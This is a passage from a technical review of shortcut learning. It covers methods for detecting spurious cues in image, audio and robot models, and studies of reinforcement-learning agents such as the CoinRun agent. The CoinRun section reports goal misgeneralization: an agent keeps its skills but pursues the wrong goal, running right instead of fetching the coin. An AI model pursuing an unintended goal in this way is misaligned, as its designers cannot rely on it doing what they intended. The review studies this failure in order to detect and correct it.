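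Neither the heatmap methods nor TCAV reliably indicated the blurred background, even when the examiner knew about it. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but only if someone had supplied pictures of them as a concept. Without those pictures, its scores for the other concepts did not differ significantly between the two kinds of model. In training-point ranking, the share of top-ranked pictures with the cue rose for all three cues, but only when the examiner started from a picture that contained the cue.

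#### What people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious cues. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Model relies on cue, no warning | Model relies on cue, warning |
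|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had received the warning and saw TCAV scores tended to reject the model that relied on a cue. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that no explanation was effective without a warning. That may be slightly too strong, because even without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores gave the faulty model a median rating one point below the normal one, while people who saw no explanation gave both the same median rating. The explanations raised some doubt, but a rating of 3 would not be low enough to keep a faulty model from being used in a hospital.

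An examiner who already suspects a tag can use a simpler test than explanations by pasting the tag into other pictures and counting the changed answers. Explanations did worst on cues that nobody suspects, which is where they would be most useful.

### Searching the model's mistakes

Newer methods try to pick out suspicious features automatically, so a person has fewer to inspect. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, start from the mistakes a trained model makes on held-out images. They need the correct class labels but no labels for the cue.

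Their main example is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training data, 95% of the birds have the matching background. Suppose a model mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird. The bird itself is in the picture, so what is missing is probably the water. If one asks which change inside the model would correct the answer, the change should add "water". Likewise, if the model mistakes a landbird on water for a waterbird, the correction should remove "water". The method has four steps:

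1. Take all pictures that the model assigns to a class, cut them into patches and record the activations a, the outputs of the network's last layer before the classifier.
2. Factorise these activations into a small number of non-negative components. Each component is a *concept*, and the patches that activate it most show what it represents.
3. For each misclassified picture, move the activations a step towards the right answer, a′ = a − d∇L, where L is the loss and d the size of the step.
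4. Record which concepts the step switches on or off.

The bias score of a concept for class y is

S = ½(E_FN + E_FP).

For images of class y that the model missed, E_FN is the share in which the step adds the concept minus the share in which it removes it. For images that the model wrongly assigned to y, E_FP is the share in which the step removes the concept minus the share in which it adds it. The score S is the average of the two. If the step adds "water" to 28 of 40 missed waterbirds and removes it from 12 of 20 images wrongly classified as waterbirds, with no changes the other way, S is ½(0.7 + 0.6) = 0.65. Vitry and colleagues flag concepts that score above 0.55.

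On Waterbirds, the flagged concepts consisted mostly of background. An automatic labeller described their patches with words such as "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" and "sea" for waterbirds. The second dataset was CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The task was to recognise blond hair, and 95% of the training pictures showed either a blond woman or a man with another hair colour. The flagged concepts showed parts of the face and hair, such as lips, eye make-up and long hair, and each correlated only weakly with gender.

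To test whether the models relied on the flagged concepts, Vitry and colleagues removed those concepts from the trained models' activations and measured accuracy on the group where the models did worst, such as waterbirds on land. As a control, they removed the same number of random concepts. The third dataset is a coloured version of the MNIST digits.

| Dataset | Unchanged model | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
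|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Coloured digits | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

The Waterbirds result is good evidence that the model relies on the background. The CelebA result is weaker, because the effect of random removal varied by 17.9 points between runs. Removing the flagged concepts harmed the coloured-digits model. Vitry and colleagues suggest that colour and shape share the same directions in that model, so removing one damages the other.

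The method can also raise false alarms. In models trained on digits whose colour had no link to the label, it flagged between one and two concepts on average, and these had almost no correlation with colour. The method also relies on enough of the bird being visible in waterbird images that the classifier misses. If reeds hide most of the bird, the corrective step may add "bird", which gives a core feature a high bias score.

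#### Dependence on conflicting cases

The search works only if the model makes telling mistakes, and most of these occur on conflicting cases. If a held-out set contains 50 conflicting cases and the model gets half of them wrong, the search has 25 telling mistakes across two classes. If the cue always matches the label, there are no conflicting cases to get wrong. In their tests on digits, Vitry and colleagues found the scores less reliable when the held-out set shared the training bias. They also call their held-out sets for Waterbirds and CelebA biased but don't state how often the cue matches the label there, so it is hard to tell how many conflicting cases the method needed.

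*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) relies on similar evidence. It searches for features shared by pictures from different classes that the model assigns to the same class. The search uses held-out data with varied cues, because a model may have memorised its training pictures and make too few mistakes on them.

### Locating an attribute that someone suspects

Sometimes an auditor suspects an attribute but can't say what it looks like. Networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, though doctors generally can't identify the features that reveal it. In Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, the proposed solution is OSCAR, which compares the heatmaps of three models:

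- the audited model T;
- a model A that predicts the suspected attribute, such as sex;
- a baseline model B, which has the same task as T but learned it from data in which the attribute and the label are unrelated.

OSCAR divides each picture into regions, ranks the regions by their average attribution, and takes the median rank of each region over the whole test set. If T uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble A's. But some resemblance is innocent, because the disease and the signs of sex may lie in the same part of the body. OSCAR therefore subtracts what B can explain and computes a partial correlation. In terms of the ordinary correlations r between the three rankings, it is

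r_TA·B = (r_TA − r_TB · r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²)).

Suppose T and A have a correlation of 0.6. If B has correlations of 0.8 with T and 0.75 with A, the partial correlation between T and A controlling for B is 0, and no shortcut is needed to explain the resemblance. If B's correlations with T and A are only 0.4 and 0.5, the partial correlation is about 0.5.

The researchers tested OSCAR on hair colour and gender in CelebA, on fluid around the lungs and sex in CheXpert chest X-rays, and on Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. In the CelebA and X-ray tests, only 50 of the 10,000 training pictures conflicted with the cue. The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for CelebA, 0.76 to 0.92 for the X-rays and 0.89 for the brain scans. As the researchers added more conflicting pictures to the training data, the correlation fell to around zero for the X-rays and below zero for CelebA.

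They also measured how well a simple classifier could predict the attribute from each audited model's internal state. For one CelebA model, the AUROC was 0.982 after training on the most biased data and 0.972 after training on the balanced data. The model encoded gender almost equally well in both cases, but its worst-group accuracy and OSCAR score differed greatly. This agrees with what Brown and colleagues found for age in chest X-rays.

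OSCAR requires attribute labels and enough data to train a balanced model. An auditor who has these can also measure accuracy in each subgroup, which is a more direct test for a shortcut. OSCAR adds the location of the regions that the audited model and the attribute predictor share.

#### Different regions in different pictures

An average over the whole dataset can hide a cue whose position varies from picture to picture. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore compute OSCAR's comparison for each picture. This gives two maps per picture, one of the regions that support the link with the attribute predictor and one of the regions that support the link with the baseline. They then sort the pictures into eight "shortcut groups" with similar pairs of maps.

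In the chest X-rays, the shortcut regions lay around the breast shadow and below the lungs, and the task regions lay in the lungs. Of the ten most typical pictures in one CelebA group, nine showed men and eight showed people with blond hair, and the model misclassified nine of the ten. The groups also help auditors choose what to inspect. The researchers formed groups on one half of the test pictures and used the groups' error rates to rank the other half. The top 20% of that ranking contained far more than 20% of the errors.

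Whether the maps show what the model relies on is less certain. The researchers covered an eighth of each picture and measured the effect on accuracy and on the gap between the best and worst subgroups. These are the results for ResNet-50, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Accuracy, task regions covered | Accuracy, random regions covered | Accuracy, shortcut regions covered | Gap, shortcut regions covered |
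|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | −10.5 | −2.4 | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| CheXpert | −4.0 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −5.9 |
| Waterbirds | −26.5 | −8.7 | +1.3 | +1.7 |
| Camelyon17 (lymph-node tissue) | −6.2 | −5.9 | −4.1 | +9.7 |
| ISIC 2019 (skin lesions) | −2.5 | −3.6 | −0.3 | +2.2 |

Covering the task regions usually lowered accuracy the most, so these maps locate evidence that the model needs. Covering the shortcut regions hardly changed accuracy on most datasets, which would also happen if the model ignored those regions. If they contained the shortcut, covering them should narrow the gap, but it did so only on CheXpert, where random masks narrowed it by almost as much (5.7 points). The evidence is better for a vision transformer, the second type of network tested. On CheXpert, covering its shortcut regions narrowed the gap by 7.3 points, while random masks widened it by 23.2.

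The mixed results may be partly due to how the maps add up evidence. A region supports the link between two models if both rank it higher than the third model would suggest, or if both rank it lower. A "shortcut region" can therefore be one that both models make little use of. Achara and colleagues warn against reading the maps as causal evidence.

The method finds places and groups of pictures, but someone has to name the attribute. The researchers suggest that auditors first use other programs to find subsets with many errors, then derive candidate attributes from those subsets.

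### Naming the cue in words

A cue in a sound recording poses the same problem as a tag in a picture, and it has led to a method that gives the auditor a list of words. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, work as follows:

1. Divide a recording into pieces of a tenth of a second, silence different combinations of them, and estimate how much each piece affects the classifier's answer.
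2. Keep the most important tenth of the recording and silence the rest.
3. Have six audio-language models describe what remains.
4. For each of these models, give its descriptions of 30 recordings of a class to a text model, which extracts five recurring concepts that are specific to the class.
5. Keep a concept if at least three of the six models support it.

The test used five target sounds. In the recordings selected for training, each target occurred together with a second sound, such as applause with laughter. The classifiers were then tested on recordings with and without the second sound. The figures average the recall for the target and for all other sounds.

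| Target and second sound | Recall with second sound | Recall without it | Matching concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | none |

The drop was statistically significant for the first four pairs, so these classifiers had learned the shortcut. The program named three of the cues clearly but described the wind only vaguely. It correctly reported no clock for the dog classifier, which had not learned to use the clock. The program found the cues even though every training recording of the target contained one, which would have left little evidence for a search through the model's mistakes to use.

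Bolaños and colleagues note that the cue concepts never appeared for classifiers trained on recordings without the second sound. This is weak evidence against false alarms, because those recordings contained no laughter to describe. The dog classifier is a proper control, since its recordings contained clocks, but it is only one case. A stronger test would take the applause classifier trained without laughter and run it on recordings that contain laughter.

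The program also reported concepts that nobody had planted. For an applause classifier trained without laughter, four of the six audio-language models supported "Beep" and three supported "Explosion". Bolaños and colleagues trace the beep to music that the silencing had cut off abruptly, and the explosion to a misidentified burst of clapping. Bolaños and colleagues knew which concepts to expect, but an auditor who didn't would have to listen to the recordings to find out that "Laughter" was a shortcut and "Beep" was not.

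### Which corrections need a named cue

Detection matters partly because most methods for correcting a shortcut require a named cue. Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods on the same artificial and real image datasets, with few training pictures and very strong cues. A *group label* records both a picture's class and whether it contains the cue.

| Method | What it does | Needs group labels |
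|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | minimises the loss of the worst group | yes |
| DFR | refits the model's last layer on a small balanced set | yes |
| P-ClArC | removes the cue's direction from the internal state | yes |
| RR-ClArC | penalises sensitivity to that direction in training | yes |
| CFKD | adds edited versions of pictures to the training data | no |

The methods that build on explanations (the last three) generally outperformed the other two, and CFKD was the most consistent. For the four methods that need group labels, Delzer and Bender used the true labels in one run and labels derived from SpRAy in another. They consider the need for labels a major obstacle, because labelling by hand is often not feasible and SpRAy worked poorly on these strongly biased data. The validation data shared the bias too, and contained too few conflicting pictures for the researchers to choose reliably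 between versions of a corrected model.

Doing without cue labels lowers worst-group accuracy. Vitry and colleagues' method reached 63.8% in the worst group of Waterbirds, while they quote 91.4% for Group DRO and 92.9% for DFR. The Group DRO and DFR figures come from a larger network that its developers retrained with group labels, so the comparison is only approximate.

Group labels don't help when the cue matches the label in every picture, because the groups in which they conflict are empty. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, penalise a model during training if its answer depends on an internal direction that represents the cue. They report that this raised worst-group accuracy to its ceiling even on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. The knowledge that the background should not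 matter came from the specification, not the labels.

### How far planted cues resemble natural ones

Planted cues let researchers count a detector's hits and misses, but they are easier to find than many natural cues. Adebayo and colleagues' tag sat in one place, belonged to one class, and swayed the model in more than 85% of the pictures where it could. Natural cues may be weaker, occur several at a time, or overlap with the core feature. Results get worse as the cues become less like a tag. Heatmaps failed on the blurred background, and the gradient method found the background in Waterbirds more clearly than gender in CelebA, which is spread over the whole face.

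A failure on a planted cue is therefore more informative than a success, because a method that misses an obvious tag will probably miss subtler cues, but one that finds the tag may still miss them. Testing with planted cues also doesn't show what else a model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues point out that their normal models may rely on other cues in the data, since the researchers could only rule out the three they had planted.

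### Deciding whether a found concept is a shortcut

Even when a method correctly identifies a feature that a model uses, someone who knows the subject has to decide whether the model should use it, as with the attributes that G-AUDIT ranked. Among the concepts that Vitry and colleagues' method flagged in CelebA was one for "not blond" whose patches showed only dark hair. Dark hair makes a person not blond, so it would normally be considered the core feature. But the patches may also contain information about the length or shape of the hair, and the researchers describe the concept as ambiguous. "Crowd Noise" is a similar case among the audio concepts. Applause usually comes from a crowd, but a classifier that depends on the murmur of a crowd would fail on a single person clapping.

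A model can also encode a concept without relying on it, and splitting its activations into concepts shows only what it encodes. Removing a concept from the activations tests reliance, but it can also remove other information, as it did with the coloured digits. Silencing parts of a recording changes the input itself, but it creates artefacts such as the beep.

Once a search has named the cue, an auditor can state how the cue relates to the classifier's answer and test that directly. For the applause classifier, the auditor could add laughter to recordings of dogs and cars and count how often the answer changes to "applause". Adding other sounds at the same loudness would show how many of those changes come from the mixing alone.

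## Game and robot agents that follow the wrong cue

Developers usually test an agent on more episodes from its training environment, such as new levels of the same game. If these episodes share the training bias, the cue still coincides with the reward, and an agent can succeed in thousands of new levels by following the cue.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents play levels they haven't seen before. A program generates the levels, so testers never run out of new ones. But the program always put the coin at the far right, so an agent could earn the same reward by learning to go right as by learning to get the coin.

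In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) separated the two rules by moving the coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 ordinary levels and tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralization* because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

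Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The 3.63-point difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding obstacles. In one level, it left the coin in view behind it and kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

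Armstrong and his co-authors, most of them from companies, were promoting their own proprietary method. It compares unlabelled pictures from the new levels with the training data and produces two possible goals, and a person chooses between them. With that one choice, their agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued both goals without it.

An agent that misses the coin may be pursuing the wrong goal or may have got stuck at the first obstacle, and a low score alone does not distinguish the two. To separate them formally, Langosco and colleagues compute how probable an agent's path is if it is heading for some goal, and how probable it is if the agent merely reacts to whatever is in front of it. They tried this on artificial paths through a small grid. For a path to the goal's old position, the negative log-probability was 14.1 under the first assumption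 and 30 under the second, so the path was much more probable if the agent had a goal. For a path that first wandered at random, the values were 72 and 69. The calculation is impractical for large environments, so in CoinRun they counted how often the agent missed the coin but still reached the end.

A few conflicting cases in training can be enough to prevent the problem. The agent did much better when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. But no fixed amount always works. In a maze game where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues varied the size of the area in the top right corner where the cheese could be. The agent kept using the location as a cue until that area was quite large.

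#### Finding out which cue the agent follows

Moving the coin shows that the agent doesn't pursue it, but doesn't show what the agent pursues instead. In training, the coin always lay next to a wall, so the agent could have learned to go to the wall or simply to go right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, so it had learned to go right.

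The agent's network also has a second output, called the *critic*, which predicts future reward and guides training. The critic's predictions were highest when the agent stood just in front of the wall, and across 950 pictures the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Someone who examined only the critic would have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall. Heatmaps of the critic were less informative than comparing pictures with and without a coin. They highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin, but, as Langosco and colleagues note, this didn't rule out that the coin mattered too.

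In another maze, they trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. Following the colour is a shortcut if the designers wanted the agent to find the line, but not if they wanted it to find the yellow object.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In the Atari game Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so an agent can position its own paddle using the height of either the ball or the opponent's paddle. New games against the same opponent can't show which one the agent uses.

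Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, looked for the answer with saliency maps, a form of the heatmaps used for image classifiers. They blurred one small region of the screen at a time and measured how much the agent's output changed:

S = ½‖u(I) − u(I′)‖².

Here I is the original picture, I′ is the blurred one, and u is the list of scores the network gives the possible moves. The agent beat the computer opponent more than 95% of the time. While the ball was approaching, the maps highlighted the agent's own paddle and little else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had overfit to this opponent, learning a precise series of moves that worked because the game was so predictable.

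The maps don't show that the agent could play without seeing the ball. The researchers blurred only the current picture, so the agent could still use its memory of where the ball had been. The blur removed only part of the signal, as Pfungst's smaller blinders did. In a preliminary test, slightly weakening the memory had the largest effect just before the ball reached the paddle. This fits the idea that the agent relied on memory, but the researchers point out that the agent may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

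Greydanus and colleagues also tested the method on a planted cue. They added pixels at the top of the screen that indicated an expert's next move, and trained agents to copy the expert. The maps for these agents looked clearly different from those for agents trained with random pixels, although the two groups' play looked the same. When 31 students compared one agent of each kind, the share who correctly identified the more robust one rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps. But a hint at the edge of the screen is easier to recognise as a problem than an opponent's paddle, which belongs in the game.

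#### Reading the decision rule

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a readable decision tree to show that their Pong agent relied on the opponent's paddle as a cue. The agent receives a list of the objects on the screen and their positions. It computes relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two paddles, and a small network learns to choose moves from these relations. The researchers then convert the network into the tree, a series of simple comparisons that ends in a move.

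Heatmaps of ordinary agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked reassuring. But a heatmap shows only which objects affect the output, not how the agent uses them, which was what mattered here. These maps don't contradict those of Greydanus and colleagues, who studied a different kind of agent with a memory.

Two changes to the opponent can test whether ordinary agents rely on it:

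- *Hide the opponent but let it play as usual.* The ball's path is the same, so the agent should still be able to return it. This is an invariance relation.
- *Keep the opponent still from the moment it hits the ball until the agent hits it back.* This must not make the agent play worse, which is a directional relation.

When the researchers hid the opponent in Pong, an ordinary agent failed even to catch the ball. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) report scores for a version in which the opponent stands still. They trained agents with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and a game ends when one side has 21 points. The agents' average score fell from 16.0 in the ordinary game to −12.6 in the altered one. PPO agents trained on the altered game scored 18.1, so the altered game is not harder to learn. A few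 human players scored −13.7 in the ordinary game and −12.2 in the altered one.

The drop shows that the agents depended on the opponent's movements. By itself, it doesn't prove that they used the opponent's paddle as a substitute for the ball, since an unfamiliar, motionless opponent might have disrupted their play in some other way. The decision tree supports the substitution explanation, but it describes a different agent. A more direct test would put the opponent's paddle at various wrong heights and check whether the agent's paddle follows it.

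With the readable agent, the researchers could also correct the problem. They removed the distance between the two paddles from the relations the agent could use and retrained it, which forced it to rely on the ball.

### Easier games that lower the score

Pong is one of many games in which a change that helps people harms trained agents. HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games, tests the relation

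score(agent, easier game) ≥ score(agent, original game).

The games' source code isn't public, so the developers change values in the console's memory while a game is running. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they can stop all the cars. In Frostbite, they can hold the floating ice blocks still. In Space Invaders, they move the protective shields one or three pixels to the right, which players may not notice.

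*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on about 30 variations of 17 games. They had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second. Some learned from the pixels on the screen, using the algorithms DQN, C51, i-DQN, PPO or IMPALA. Others received a list of objects, like the readable Pong agent. Every type of agent did significantly worse on the variations overall.

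To check that the variations were easier, the researchers recruited about 130 people online and assigned each person one of 15 games, each with one variation. Participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15. People did much better on the variation in 11 games and noticeably better in two. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze, perhaps because they were tired. The variation always came last, so extra practice may explain some of the improvement.

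On the same 15 variations, IMPALA's score fell by more than 50% in ten games, and the other pixel-based algorithms lost even more. IMPALA's average across all the variations was still above that of expert human players, so a large drop doesn't always mean poor play. The readable agents had the smallest overall drop, about 20%. Changes in colour hardly affected agents that received lists of objects, but most changes to how a game worked lowered their scores considerably.

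#### Whether unfamiliarity explains the drop

One objection is that an altered game lies outside the training distribution, so a drop in performance shows only that the agent has never seen it. Blüml and colleagues agree that this would be a problem if the altered game were harder, as in earlier tests, because the agent might lack the skill to adapt. But they argue that their variations are easier and need no new skill. People who learned the original game can play them at once, so an agent that can't must have learned something other than the intended rule.

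This accounts for difficulty but not unfamiliarity. A network may fail on any picture that looks new to it, even if it has not learned to rely on a particular cue. The pixelated photographs in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment also lowered accuracy without revealing a shortcut. If moving the shields in Space Invaders by a pixel lowers an agent's score, the agent is fragile, but it is hard to tell which cue it was following. New colours can't affect the object-based agents, so their failures must come from the rules they learned for choosing moves.

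An altered game can also remove the agent's source of points. The earlier HackAtari study included agents trained directly on the variations, which makes this visible. The table shows average scores:

| Game and change | PPO, original game | PPO, altered game | PPO trained on altered game | People, original game | People, altered game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars black | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
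| Freeway, all cars equally fast | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

In the first three rows, agents trained on the altered game did about as well as agents trained and tested on the original, so the altered game is learnable and the drop reflects what the original agents had learned. In Donkey Kong and Kangaroo, even agents trained on the easier game scored zero. The aim in Kangaroo is to reach a young kangaroo at the top of the screen, but a player can also earn points by punching monkeys and collecting fruit. Without monkeys, the agent could score only by collecting fruit or completing the climb, and it evidently learned to do neither. The game rewards punching monkeys, though the agent's designers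 may not have wanted an agent that does only that. The zero score therefore reflects the choice of reward more than a misleading cue.

### Robot data collected in separate pieces

Robots that follow instructions can learn shortcuts from the way researchers pool their data. Many use a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers train these models on demonstrations from many sources. The largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment, has more than a million episodes.

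Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, gave three models trained on this collection the instruction "put the spoon on the towel" in a simulated scene. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead. Both tasks were in the training data, but they came from different sub-datasets. The look of the scene apparently determined which task the models performed.

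The researchers examined 27 sub-datasets and found two likely causes. The pictures within each sub-dataset were much less varied than those in common image datasets, because each laboratory tends to film the same table from the same angle. The collection was also *fragmented*, meaning that the sub-datasets hardly overlapped.

They calculated how these properties link a task-relevant factor u, such as the target object, to an irrelevant factor v, such as the camera angle. Suppose there are two equally large sub-datasets that share no objects and no camera angles, and that u and v are independent within each one. A measure of their dependence in the pooled data, normalised to lie between 0 and 1, is then

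Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v in both sub-datasets, in bits. If each sub-dataset has one object and one camera angle, C is 0 and the dependence is 1, so the angle reveals exactly which object to pick up. If each has four equally common objects and four equally common angles, C is 8 and the dependence falls to one third. The angle still reveals which sub-dataset an episode comes from, but not which of the four objects is the target. Overlap between the sub-datasets weakens the link further.

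Experiments in a simulator supported this. Xing and colleagues trained three kinds of model on two sub-datasets, each with its own camera angles and object positions, and tested them with the angles exchanged. More variety within the sub-datasets and smaller differences between them generally reduced the models' reliance on the shortcut. But variety helped only if it was independent of the task. When they increased the number of camera angles from two to ten and gave each task its own angle, one model's success rate on the exchanged angles fell to zero.

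They then tested π0, a model pretrained on large robot datasets, on a real robot arm. They trained it further on two tasks, each filmed from a different angle. When they swapped the angles, it succeeded in 20% of trials, and human raters gave it a shortcut score of 0.6, where 0 means no shortcut. Adding demonstrations with a third object filmed from both angles raised success to 75% and lowered the shortcut score to 0. Generating artificial views of each task from the other angle also improved on the original results, with 55% success and a score of 0.15.

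These experiments show that fragmentation can produce a shortcut when there are two small sub-datasets and a known cue. Fragmentation could plausibly do the same in Open X-Embodiment, but this is still a hypothesis, and Xing and colleagues say they have not identified the specific cues that models learn from that dataset. The choice of the Coke can over the spoon could depend on the background, the camera angle, the look of the robot arm, or a combination of these.

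### Crossing the instruction with the cue

The October 2026 study *When Listening Becomes Easier* uses the same kind of exchange to measure how often a robot follows the cue instead of the instruction. In training, task A always appears with cue A and task B with cue B. The researchers then test the robot on the original pairs and on the crossed pairs, A with cue B and B with cue A. The test requires the robot to attempt the same task when only the cue changes and a different task when only the instruction changes.

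The *shortcut rate* is the share of all crossed episodes in which the robot attempts the task that the cue suggests. In the first experiment, the two tasks involved bowls in different positions, and the cue was the camera angle. An episode counted as a shortcut if the gripper was closer to the wrong bowl position when it first closed. The results are averages over three training runs:

| Model | Success, original pairs | Success, crossed pairs | Shortcut rate |
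|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 34% | 4% | 17% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |

All six models failed in at least 90% of the crossed episodes, but their shortcut rates show that they did not all fail for the same reason. π0 nearly always went for the wrong bowl, while SmolVLA never did. Something else must have caused SmolVLA's failures, such as difficulty carrying out the movement from an unfamiliar angle. A robot that ignores its instruction needs different training from one that follows it clumsily.

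A second simulated experiment shows this more clearly. The robot had to put a cube on a mat to its left or right, and the cue was the background colour. SmolVLA succeeded in 98% of the original pairs and 5% of the crossed ones. SmolVLA-V1, which differs only in its underlying vision-language model, succeeded in 90% and 0%. The shortcut rate was 0% for SmolVLA and 100% for SmolVLA-V1.

Intermediate rates are harder to interpret. A robot choosing at random between two bowls would have a shortcut rate of about 50%, so SmolVLA-V1's 45% in the first experiment isn't clear evidence that it followed the camera angle. Its rate also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 26 points. Counting how often the robot goes for the wrong bowl in the original pairs would provide a control.

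#### Measuring the cue's influence inside the model

The researchers also devised a measure that doesn't require the robot to move. They show the model the first picture of a training episode together with the other task's instruction, and record its internal state h just before it chooses an action. They compare h with two averages from the original pairs: c_task, for the pair with the same instruction, and c_cue, for the pair with the same cue. The *action margin* is

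m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

A positive value means the internal state is closer to the one for the cue's task. Across 21 combinations of models and camera angles, the action margin and the shortcut rate had a rank correlation of 0.83. An auditor can therefore get an early warning by swapping the instructions, using only the biased training pictures.

To reduce the shortcut, the researchers trained the part of the model that processes pictures so that the task would be hard to guess from its output. In the first experiment, this lowered π0's shortcut rate from 99% to 0% and raised its success on the crossed pairs from 0% to 48%. A simple classifier could still identify the task from the model's internal representation of the pictures, so the model still encoded the cue even though it no longer relied on it. The method was less reliable for π0.5, which kept a shortcut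 rate of about 90% in one of three training runs.

#### Cups and towels on a real robot

The researchers tested two cues on a real robot that had to put a cup on the left or right target. In one condition, the cup's colour indicated the side, and in the other, a blue towel in the background indicated it as well.

| Cue and model | Success, original pairs | Success, crossed pairs | Shortcut rate |
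|---|---|---|---|
| Cup colour, SmolVLA | 95% | 77.5% | 0% |
| Cup colour, SmolVLA-V1 | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| Cup colour and towel, SmolVLA | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Cup colour and towel, SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

SmolVLA took no shortcuts in either simulated experiment, but it took some here when the cue was strong enough. A model that passes the test with one cue may therefore fail it with another. Each figure comes from a single training run, and each crossed condition had only 40 trials. In the second condition, the towel and the cup's colour always changed together, so it isn't clear whether the robots followed the towel alone or the combination. Finding out would require moving the towel while keeping the cup's colour matched to the instruction.

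## Language-model agents and the records used to test them

Many language-model agents save a record of each task. The record contains the *trajectory* (the sequence of the agent's actions and observations) and often whether the agent succeeded. Before a new task, the agent retrieves similar records and adds them to the model's prompt, so a misleading pattern in the records can change the agent's behaviour without any training. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that when an agent retrieves records containing errors, the errors carry over to similar tasks.

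Accurate records can also mislead an agent. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) shows this with examples from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In tasks such as "put a cooled tomato on the countertop", agents tend to visit the fridge early and to succeed. Across task types, going to the fridge first had a correlation of 0.62 with success. An agent that reads such records might conclude that it should always start at the fridge, even when it has to heat or clean something.

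### Two checks for a misleading pattern

The type of task affects both where the agent goes and how likely it is to succeed, so it is a common cause of the two. The researchers used two checks to confirm that a common cause explains a correlation, and kept only the patterns that passed both.

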